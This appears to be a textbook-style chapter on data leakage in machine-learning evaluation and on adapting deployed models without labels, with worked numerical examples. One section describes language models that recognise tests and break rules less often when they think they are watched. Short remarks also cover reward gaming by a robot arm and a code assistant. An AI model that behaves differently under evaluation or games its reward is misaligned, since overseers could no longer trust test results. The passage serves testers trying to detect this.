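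Part of LEAP's lead comes from zooming at test time, which the other students in the table did not do on the six benchmarks. With the same zooming procedure, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model reached 75.4%, and a student trained only on OPD-Aha's target reached 81.9%. Teaching the student when and where to look therefore added 0.4 points on average, but 3.3 on ZoomBench.

The student had to be trained on where to look and when to look together. Without either kind of training, it used its built-in zoom tool on 13% of questions. Training it only on where to look raised this to 33%, training it only on when to look lowered it to 2%, and training it on both raised it to 87%. When Dai and colleagues replaced the reward for overlap with one for correct answers, the regions the student chose contained the relevant detail only 43% of the time, compared with 79% for LEAP, because a student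 that still has the whole image can answer correctly after zooming in on the wrong place.

LEAP reduces the false confidence but does not remove it. The student still says "yes" to false claims ten points more often than the untrained model. When Dai and colleagues covered the relevant part of the image, the student also declined to answer 35.5 points less often.

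## Leakage of training-only information into inputs and tests

A distilled student never receives z, so its test score should predict its performance in deployment. This holds only if the test inputs resemble deployment inputs and the test items played no part in training. When either condition fails, the test score is usually too high, even though the training run may look normal.

### A treatment code written after the diagnosis

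Suppose a hospital wants to predict at admission which patients have a serious infection. It trains a model on completed records, which contain the symptoms, the first blood tests and a treatment code that doctors enter after the diagnosis. Of the 1,000 patients in the test set, 200 had the infection. The code appears for 190 of them, and for 10 uninfected patients who received the same treatment for another reason.

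A model can ignore the symptoms and predict an infection whenever the code is present. It is then right for 190 + 790 = 980 patients, a test accuracy of 98%. At admission the code is blank for everyone, so the deployed model always predicts "no infection". Its accuracy falls to 80%, and it detects none of the 200 infected patients. A model trained without the code might detect 140 of them and raise 60 false alarms, for an accuracy of 88%. This model would be the better one to deploy, even though its test accuracy is ten points lower.

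The code also keeps the model from learning about symptoms, because little error remains to learn from once the code explains nearly every label. TRAM's features were poor for the same reason when z was the label. The hospital could have given the code only to a teacher, but the student would have learned little from it because the code almost repeats the label.

In *Leakage in data mining* (2012), Kaufman and colleagues define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) restates the rule in terms of time, requiring that information be legitimately available when the model makes its prediction. A strong correlation with the outcome does not by itself make an input leakage. A model that makes its prediction at admission can use a nearly decisive blood test if the result is already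 available, but not a weak clue recorded the next day.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a published model that used blood-pressure drugs as an input to predict high blood pressure. A new patient has not yet been prescribed these drugs, and there is little left to predict for a patient who has. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for research that uses machine learning, notes that a commercial sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic used antibiotics as an input. Such inputs may still be available in deployment. The tool can correctly flag patients who are already on antibiotics, but their doctors probably already suspect an infection.

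Information from after the time of prediction can also enter through a summary. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), on predicting course results from students' activity on a learning platform, states the rule formally. If τ(r) is the time of record r and t is the time of the prediction, the input must be a function of only those records with τ(r) ≤ t, and later records must be removed before any averaging or joining of tables. Suppose a student logs in four times a week for five weeks and then drops out of a 15-week course. The average over the first five weeks is 4, but the average over the whole course is 20/15, or about 1.3. Using 1.3 as an input for a prediction in week five would leak information about the later dropout.

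Strong leaks can be easy to notice. In *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of dropout among engineering students, implausibly perfect scores revealed two administrative variables recorded after the outcome. A leak that raises accuracy from 85% to 88% would not raise the same suspicion.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in published research. Their 2023 paper lists 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest update, from May 2024, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, lists 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. Only seven of these reviews list illegitimate variables among the problems. One of the seven, on law, found faults in 156 of 171 papers, and those 156 make up almost a quarter of the 648.

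Kapoor and Narayanan's total is a lower bound, not a rate, because they looked for reviews that reported errors, and most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. *scicode-lint* (2026) gives a rate for one field, citing a 2025 finding that 45% of the MRI studies in a meta-analysis had procedures consistent with leakage.

Leakage can also reverse a paper's conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in four papers on predicting civil wars, one of which had used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. After the corrections, complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

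### Drains and ink in the picture

Timestamps on variables do not help when the late information is part of an image. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out of the chest. An X-ray taken afterwards may show both the collapse and the drain, so a model could use the drain to identify the collapse, as it could use a treatment code.

In the X-rays used in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025), a chest tube is a strong clue to a collapsed lung. A tube appears in 1,753 of the 2,379 images with a collapsed lung and in 266 of the 2,379 images without one. Checking only for a tube would therefore classify 81% of the images correctly, but it would miss every patient with a collapsed lung who has not yet been treated, and these are the patients who need a diagnosis.

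Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.940 on images with chest drains and 0.770 on images without them, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026).

Larger pretrained models have the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested eight foundation models on the smallest quarter of the collapses. With only a new output layer trained on the X-rays, MedImageInsights found 97% of these collapses when the image contained a tube and 50% when it did not. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the second figure to 72%, while the other seven models stayed below 60%. Only 138 of the small collapses appeared without a tube, so the individual figures are imprecise, but every model found a much smaller share of the collapses when there was no tube.

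The tube did not help the models draw a segmentation mask of the collapse. After fine-tuning, their masks overlapped poorly with the true ones with or without a tube, and slightly worse when a tube was present. A tube indicates that a lung has collapsed, but not where the edge of the lung lies. Asking for a mask is therefore a useful check on a classifier that does suspiciously well.

Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and reports. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This is weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains, because each group contains both collapsed and healthy lungs, and a drain cannot help to rank images that all have one. The drain labels were also unreliable. In three of the five images they inspected, the label "no drain" was wrong.

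Patients with and without drains may differ in other ways, such as how ill they are, so a cleaner experiment changes only the trace. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink from a surgical skin marker, then cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

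| Images | Harmless moles classified correctly | Melanomas found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 84.1% | 95.7% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 45.8% | 100% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 97.2% | 100% | 0.993 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. The researchers suggest that ink was more common beside melanomas in the training images, and that the network therefore learned to treat it as a sign of cancer. Relying on drains causes the opposite error, in which a network misses untreated patients.

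Cropping worked well here, but it is not a general cure: blanking out the skin around each lesion made Bisla and Choromanska's classifier worse.

*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) counts clues that are present in training but missing in deployment as leakage, because the test overestimates how well the model will generalize. The paper also considers the opposing view, under which a network that relies on ink, for example, has learned the wrong thing but nothing has leaked. The overestimate arises only if the test images contain the same clues as the training images, as they usually do when both come from one archive.

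### Test items that reach training

A test can fail even when the inputs are legitimate, if the model was trained on the test items. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compares the same analysis done correctly and with a single deliberate error on 2,047 tabular data sets. Putting copies of test rows into the training data caused the largest errors, raising the AUC by more than 0.07 at the most extreme settings. Decision trees were affected most because they can memorise single rows, while naive Bayes, which keeps only summary statistics for each class, was affected least.

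Test labels can influence a model even if no test row enters the training data. A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test labels to choose it. Suppose ten models are equally good, and their measured AUCs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 × 0.03 ≈ 0.046 above the true AUC.

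Roth found that keeping the best of ten runs that differed only in their random seed raised the AUC by 0.045 on average, although the effect had disappeared at 5,000 examples. Choosing among model configurations by test score raised it by 0.040. Using the test data to decide when to stop training, much as Yang and colleagues did with their search results, added only 0.008. Scaling the inputs with averages that include the test rows, an error that textbooks stress, made almost no difference. It is not yet known whether these errors rank the same way for images and text.

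Test items can also overlap with training items without being copies. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images, with images of the same patients in both sets. The model could use what it had learned about those patients, which would not help with new ones. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, note that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people amount to only 30 independent cases if the model is meant for new people. Repeating a faulty split many times gives a stable score, but the score still doesn't measure how well the model works on new people.

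Language models are especially prone to test leakage because their training text comes largely from the web, where many test questions are published with their answers. Suppose a fifth of a test has leaked, and a model answers 95% of those questions correctly but 50% of the rest. Its score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 50 = 59%, nine points too high. Test questions can also enter later training, as when Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on the same programming problems they had used to train it.

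Testing models on new questions can reveal such overlap, but a lower score does not prove it. In 2019, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, and every model scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. Roth takes this as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the old scores. But Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, since the models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one.

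### Models that can tell a test from real use

Even a test with new items can give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test. Test tasks can contain telltale signs, such as invented company names or a temptation placed where the model is bound to find it, and some language models have written in their reasoning that a task looked like a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the tasks that look real and 1% of those that look like tests, and that it recognises 90% of tests. The measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, while the rate in use is close to 10%. Adding test tasks of the same kind would only make the 1.9% estimate more precise. Testers can instead build tasks from records of real use and check whether a classifier can distinguish them from real tasks. They can also give the model the same task with and without the suspicious cues, as the researchers did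 with the ink. Counting how often a model mentions being tested is less reliable, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Checks before deployment

To keep the treatment code out of the inputs, the hospital needs to know when each variable's value reached the system, which can be hours after a nurse took the sample. It then fixes the time of prediction and removes everything that arrived later, before computing any summaries. Testing on more recent records does not replace this step, because those records also contain the code once they are complete.

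How to split the data depends on what will be new in deployment, as Baygin and colleagues stress. A model for new patients should be tested on patients absent from training, and a model for new hospitals on hospitals held out entirely. A model that will predict the future should be tested on records later than its training records. Roth found that on data sets that changed over time, random splits gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average than splits by time, while on other data sets there was almost no difference. Splitting by source can expose a model that relies on one hospital's way of producing images, but it is less likely to expose one that relies on drains, because every hospital uses them.

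Engineers can check a suspicious variable by blanking it in the test records or by retraining the model without it. Blanking the treatment code lowers the accuracy from 98% to 80%, which is the accuracy the model will have in use. Retraining without the code gives 88%, the accuracy that the legitimate variables can support. A large drop does not prove leakage, since removing a decisive blood test would also cause one. Someone who knows how the hospital keeps its records still has to find out when the value becomes available.

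A trial under deployment conditions can reveal unsuspected leaks. The hospital runs the model on patients as they arrive, stores each prediction with the inputs available at that moment, and compares it with the later diagnosis. Doctors should not see the predictions during the trial, because acting on them could change the outcomes. Kapoor and Narayanan note that such a small-scale deployment is a common recommendation for commercial systems but is of little use to researchers with no product to deploy. The trial also has to wait for the outcomes, which may take days for an infection but a year for a model that predicts twelve-month treatment results.

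## Adapting a deployed model without labels, masks or rewards

A model that passed a realistic test can still fail when conditions change. A docking robot trained on dry concrete may have to work on a wet floor, and a driving model trained in summer will encounter fog and snow. During training, a low reward or a mismatch with a segmentation mask would have been used to correct the model, but in deployment it has only its inputs and its own outputs.

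How much a model can learn from unlabeled inputs depends on the kind of change. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) separates covariate shift from concept shift. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same, as when fog makes cars fainter. In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. Unlabeled inputs can reveal a covariate shift but may give no sign of a concept shift. In the earlier example of a second hospital, no number of unlabeled patients would reveal the higher rate of disease, because their x is the same as before.

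### A second task that needs no reward

*Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) trained policies on a second task whose correct answers come from the robot's own data. Training on this task could therefore continue during deployment, when no reward was available.

Their network has three parts. An encoder E turns the camera image x_t into features, an action head A chooses the action from those features, and a prediction head P performs the second task. For motor control, this task is inverse dynamics: P receives the features of two successive images and predicts the action a_t that the robot took between them. The robot has a record of that action, so the loss needs no outside measurement:

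L = ‖a_t − P(E(x_t), E(x_{t+1}))‖².

If the robot moved its arm by 0.5 and P predicts 0.2, the loss is 0.09. Hansen and colleagues predict the action rather than the next image's features because an encoder could make predicting features trivial by giving every image the same ones.

Training minimises

J(θ_E, θ_A) + αL(θ_E, θ_P),

where J is the reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the expected reward rises, θ stands for the parameters of each part, and α sets the weight of the second task. In deployment nobody can compute J, so the algorithm uses only L. At each time step it does the following:

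1. It receives a new image and computes L for the latest movement.
2. It makes one update with step size η: θ_E ← θ_E − η∇L and θ_P ← θ_P − η∇L, each with the gradient for its own parameters.
3. It chooses the next action with the updated encoder and the unchanged action head.

If a new background disturbs the features, P predicts the actions badly. Adjusting the encoder until P predicts them well again may also restore the features the action head learned to use.

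The table shows the average total reward on simulated control tasks, nine with new colours and eight with videos playing in the background.

| Policy | New colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 467 | 497 |
| Trained with randomly varied colours | 464 | 470 |
| Second task in training only | 489 | 533 |
| Second task in training and deployment | 532 | 569 |

With video backgrounds, about half of the gain over ordinary training came from learning the second task before deployment and half from adapting afterwards. The updates have to accumulate, since the average with new colours was only 497 when the algorithm discarded each update after a single step. Performance did not decline in attempts ten times as long.

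Hansen and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation to push a cube to a marked spot, then ran it on a physical robot arm. On a patterned tablecloth, which also increased the friction, the success rate rose from 64% with a fixed policy to 88% with adaptation. Under moving disco lights, it rose from 72% to 84%. Each figure comes from 25 runs, so the larger gain, 24 points, is only about two standard errors. In a larger simulated test that changed the object, the arm's mounting and its speed together, the success rate was 48% without adaptation and 76% with it.

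### When the second task pulls the wrong way

The same method made an agent much worse at navigating a maze. The table shows the total reward for two choices of second task after the maze's appearance changed. In rotation prediction, the algorithm turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the angle.

| Change | Inverse dynamics, fixed | Inverse dynamics, adapted | Rotation, fixed | Rotation, adapted |
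|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | −302 | −428 | −206 | −74 |
| Floor | −47 | −530 | −294 | −209 |
| Ceiling | 166 | −508 | 128 | 281 |
| Lights | 239 | −460 | −84 | 312 |

A small gradient step that lowers L, with step size η, changes the main-task loss J by about −η ∇J·∇L, where both gradients are taken with respect to the encoder's parameters. The main task therefore improves only if the dot product of the two gradients is positive. Suppose the encoder has two parameters, ∇J is (2, 1) and η is 0.01. If ∇L is (1, −1), the dot product is 1 and J falls by about 0.01. If ∇L is (1, −3), the dot product is −1 and J rises by about 0.01, even though L falls five times as much as in the first case. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for a simple class of models, correlated gradients are enough for this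 kind of adaptation to help.

The deployed agent cannot check the condition, because ∇J requires the reward. Hansen and colleagues suggest that inverse dynamics suits motor control and rotation suits tasks that require understanding a scene, but they found out which self-supervised task suited the maze by measuring the reward there. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) points out that a network can often use the horizon alone to tell how an outdoor photograph has been rotated, so it can reach a low loss without recognising anything in the scene.

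Whatever the second task, the action head stays fixed and L does not reward better actions. On a wet floor, for example, the images that follow each braking command change. The inverse dynamics loss can reflect that change, but nothing in L rewards braking earlier.

### Test-time training and entropy minimisation

Hansen and colleagues adapted their method from test-time training, which Sun and colleagues developed for image classifiers. The classifier learns to predict rotations alongside its main task. For each new image, the algorithm updates the encoder ten times on the rotation task using randomly cropped and flipped copies, classifies the image and discards the updates. An online version makes one update per image and keeps it. A classifier trained on small photographs correctly classified 41.4% of video frames. Adding the rotation task in training raised this to 42.4%, and online adaptation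 raised it to 45.4%.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, dropped the second task, so their method also works on classifiers whose training did not prepare for it. Tent lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c. Suppose a model gives a pixel probabilities of 0.6 for "road", 0.3 for "pavement" and 0.1 for "grass". The entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the entropy falls to 0.61. If the pixel is road, its cross-entropy with the correct label also falls, from 0.51 to 0.22. If it is pavement, the cross-entropy rises from 1.20 to 1.90. The entropy falls by the same amount in both cases.

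A model can reach zero entropy on any single input by becoming certain of its current favourite. To make this harder, Tent changes only parameters that all the inputs in a batch share. These belong to the normalisation layers, which compute

output = γ(input − μ)/σ + β

for each feature. Tent takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the current batch and adjusts only γ and β, less than 1% of the parameters, to lower the entropy. On ImageNet photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage, the error rate was 49.9% with the new μ and σ alone and 44.0% with Tent. But when a classifier trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers in street photographs, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. More confidence does not help when most of the predictions are wrong.

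*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested Tent on small photographs with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The table gives percent accuracy for three of the levels.

| Severity | Fixed model | New μ and σ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

Over all 75 conditions, Tent gained 13.3 points, but 12.2 of them came without minimising entropy. Tent was worse than the fixed model in six conditions, all mild changes such as slightly altered brightness, where the fixed model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, about one point in the example given.

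Errors can also build up, because each update depends on predictions that earlier updates have altered. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no decline over 256 batches. Maharana and colleagues report that on the same kind of images, Tent's error can exceed 50% after ten rounds through all 15 kinds of damage, compared with 43.5% for a model that never adapts. Ten rounds are about 7,500 batches of 200 images, so the shorter test may have ended before the problem appeared.

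### Segmentation in fog and at night

A segmentation network can adapt in the same ways. Maharana and colleagues compiled results for a network trained on clear-weather street images from Cityscapes and then run for ten rounds on images taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. The scores are mean IoU in percent.

| Method | Night | Average of the four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 40.3 | 56.7 |
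| Tent | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| CoTTA | 42.8 | 59.3 |
| Hybrid-TTA | 45.5 | 62.2 |

Tent did worse than no adaptation here. Maharana and colleagues attribute this to the network's use of normalisation that does not depend on batches.

CoTTA, which Qin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains the model on pseudo-labels, which are predictions used as if they were labels. A teacher, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the model's, produces them by averaging its predictions over several altered copies of each image. CoTTA also resets a few randomly chosen parameters to their original values at every step, which limits how far the model can drift. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) sets a separate confidence threshold for the pseudo-labels of each image and class. It reports 62.9, slightly above the best result in the table.

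These safeguards do not always work. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), CoTTA's segmentation deteriorated over repeated simulated drives from day to night at every learning rate tried, and how much it deteriorated depended strongly on the rate. Engineers normally choose the rate by comparing scores on labeled images, which are unavailable in this setting. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that adjusting the normalisation layers of a model pretrained on images and text worked well for noise and blur but was less competitive for natural changes of style or for telling similar classes apart.

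### Agreement as a substitute for an answer key

A language model can produce a pseudo-label by solving the same problem several times and taking the most common answer. TTRL (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) rewards the attempts that agree with this majority. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the majority for self-distillation instead. The model makes eight attempts. If at least half of them give the same answer, the longest attempt with that answer becomes the teacher's worked solution, and the student learns from the teacher's probabilities on the attempts that gave a different answer.

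Suppose five attempts end in 12, two end in 15 and one breaks off without an answer. The teacher then receives a solution ending in 12, and training changes the two attempts that ended in 15, even if 15 is the correct answer.

Taking a majority vote over more attempts helps on problems the model usually solves, but it makes the model's usual mistakes look more certain. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the attempts are independent. If each attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority of nine is right 73% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time.

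Li and colleagues compared the majority answers with the answer key on 64 problems. Of the problems that received a pseudo-label, 13.3% had a wrong one. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training signal | Direct mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 76.1 |
| Majority answer as reward (TTRL) | 43.5 | 77.0 |
| Majority solution given to the teacher | 54.3 | 78.0 |
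| Correct solution given to the teacher | 52.0 | 78.0 |

The model's own solutions were at least as useful as correct ones, but this does not mean that the vote found the right answers. When the teacher received the majority answer without the reasoning, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. In another test, a looser threshold of 30% agreement gave the best result, although it lets in less reliable answers. Both findings fit earlier evidence that self-distillation works nearly as well with wrong solutions, and that much of the gain in direct mode has other causes. Li and colleagues trained each version only once and reported its best checkpoint.

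### When the reward model drifts

A deployed robot could get its reward from a classifier that predicts success from camera images. But the classifier is also a trained model, so a change in lighting can cause errors in both the classifier and the policy.

In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed success classifier with one that kept learning while a robot arm learned to push a piece of candy and to put away a medicine box. They changed the scene twice during each training run, and a person confirmed successes. The score averaged the classifier's accuracy on confirmed successes with its accuracy on all other images, so guessing would give 50%. The fixed classifier fell to about 46% on the candy task and 40% on the medicine box task. The one that kept learning dropped after each change, once to about 65%, but finished at about 96% on the candy task and 91% on the medicine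 box task.

When the classifier is updated, an image counts as a success only if a person confirmed it, and every other image provisionally counts as a failure. The classifier's own predictions are never used as labels, because a false positive could then become a training example and make further false positives more likely. A new version must score above 92% on held-out images before it influences the rewards, and it is then phased in.

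The scores measure agreement with the person's confirmations, so successes that the person failed to confirm count as failures. The robot's success rate is more direct evidence. Under strongly changed lighting, the complete system succeeded in 93% of candy trials and 73% of medicine-box trials, compared with 70% and 47% when the classifier stayed fixed. These figures come from one selected policy per version. The complete system also trained on recordings with artificially altered lighting, so its success does not come from the classifier alone. Above all, the classifier recovered because a person was still present to confirm successes, and many deployed robots lack that signal.

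### Keep learning or freeze the model

Some deployed systems still receive a reward. For example, a program that suggests code can record whether the programmer accepts each suggestion. Yet developers often train such systems once and then stop updating them. In *Position* (June 2026), Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi argue against this practice in what they call measurable deployment, where a trustworthy reward remains available but the agent cannot learn a perfect policy with the resources it has.

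A fixed policy can become outdated when the agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when recommendations alter what people like. The surroundings also change by themselves, through seasons or wear on machinery. The operator's goals may change, and situations may arise that never occurred in training. In one simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy failed as friction increased, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

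Behdin and colleagues' main commercial examples are Cursor Tab, which completes code, and the ride service Lyft. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers collect feedback and release an updated model every 1.5 to 2 hours. It made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft's system learns from the results of matching drivers with riders, and the company credits it with over $30 million in extra revenue a year. They do not compare either system with one retrained on the same feedback less often, such as monthly, so the figures do not show how much the frequent updates contribute.

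The argument for freezing a deployed model is that engineers can test it at length, record its failures and know that users will get the same model. After an update, the old test results describe a model that is no longer in use. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is not safe either, because it degrades as the world changes or needs people to intervene. This is a good argument against leaving a model unchanged for years, but a weaker one against retraining it regularly and testing each new version before release, which they accept as a form of continual learning. Their remaining objection is that people, rather than the agent, then decide when to update. Where a bad update could injure someone, waiting for that decision may be worth the lost performance.

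Their recommendations include continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can activate if the learner misbehaves. Lyft alternated between its old and new policies and compared the results before using the new one everywhere. The argument also depends on a trustworthy reward. A code assistant could raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only short, obvious completions, much as the robot arm earned a high score for opening the wrong drawer.

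Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to deployments with a reward. Instruments can score every situation a robot vacuum cleaner faces in the factory, they note, but feedback in a home is sporadic at best. For settings like the home, they point to monitored decision processes, in which a learned reward model supplies the missing rewards.

### Labels that arrive late or only for some cases

Many deployments fall between these extremes. A programmer accepts or rejects a code suggestion within seconds, but a diagnosis or the result of a treatment arrives much later, and segmentation masks are available only if someone draws them.

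A label that arrives late is still useful for supervised learning, because the correct diagnosis for a scan does not depend on which version of the model classified it. A late reward is harder to use in a policy-gradient update, because the update needs actions chosen by the current policy, and the policy may have changed since the rewarded action. This is one reason Cursor Tab uses short cycles.

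Partial labels can mislead if the missing cases differ from the others. Zhang and colleagues express this for their robot as

P(confirmed | x) = q(x) P(success | x),

where q(x) is the chance that a person confirms a success. Suppose the robot succeeds in 80% of attempts in both a bright room and a dim one, but people confirm 90% of the successes in the bright room and only 45% in the dim one. The confirmed success rates are then 72% and 36%. A reward model trained on these confirmations would learn that the robot fails more often in dim light.

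Engineers can check whether adaptation is helping by labeling only the cases where the adapted model and a frozen copy of the original disagree, since the other cases cannot change the difference in accuracy. Suppose the models disagree on 40 of 1,000 images, and an expert finds the adapted model right on 28, the frozen one right on 10, and neither right on 2. The adapted model is then 1.8 percentage points more accurate on the 1,000 images, and the comparison needed 40 labels instead of 1,000.
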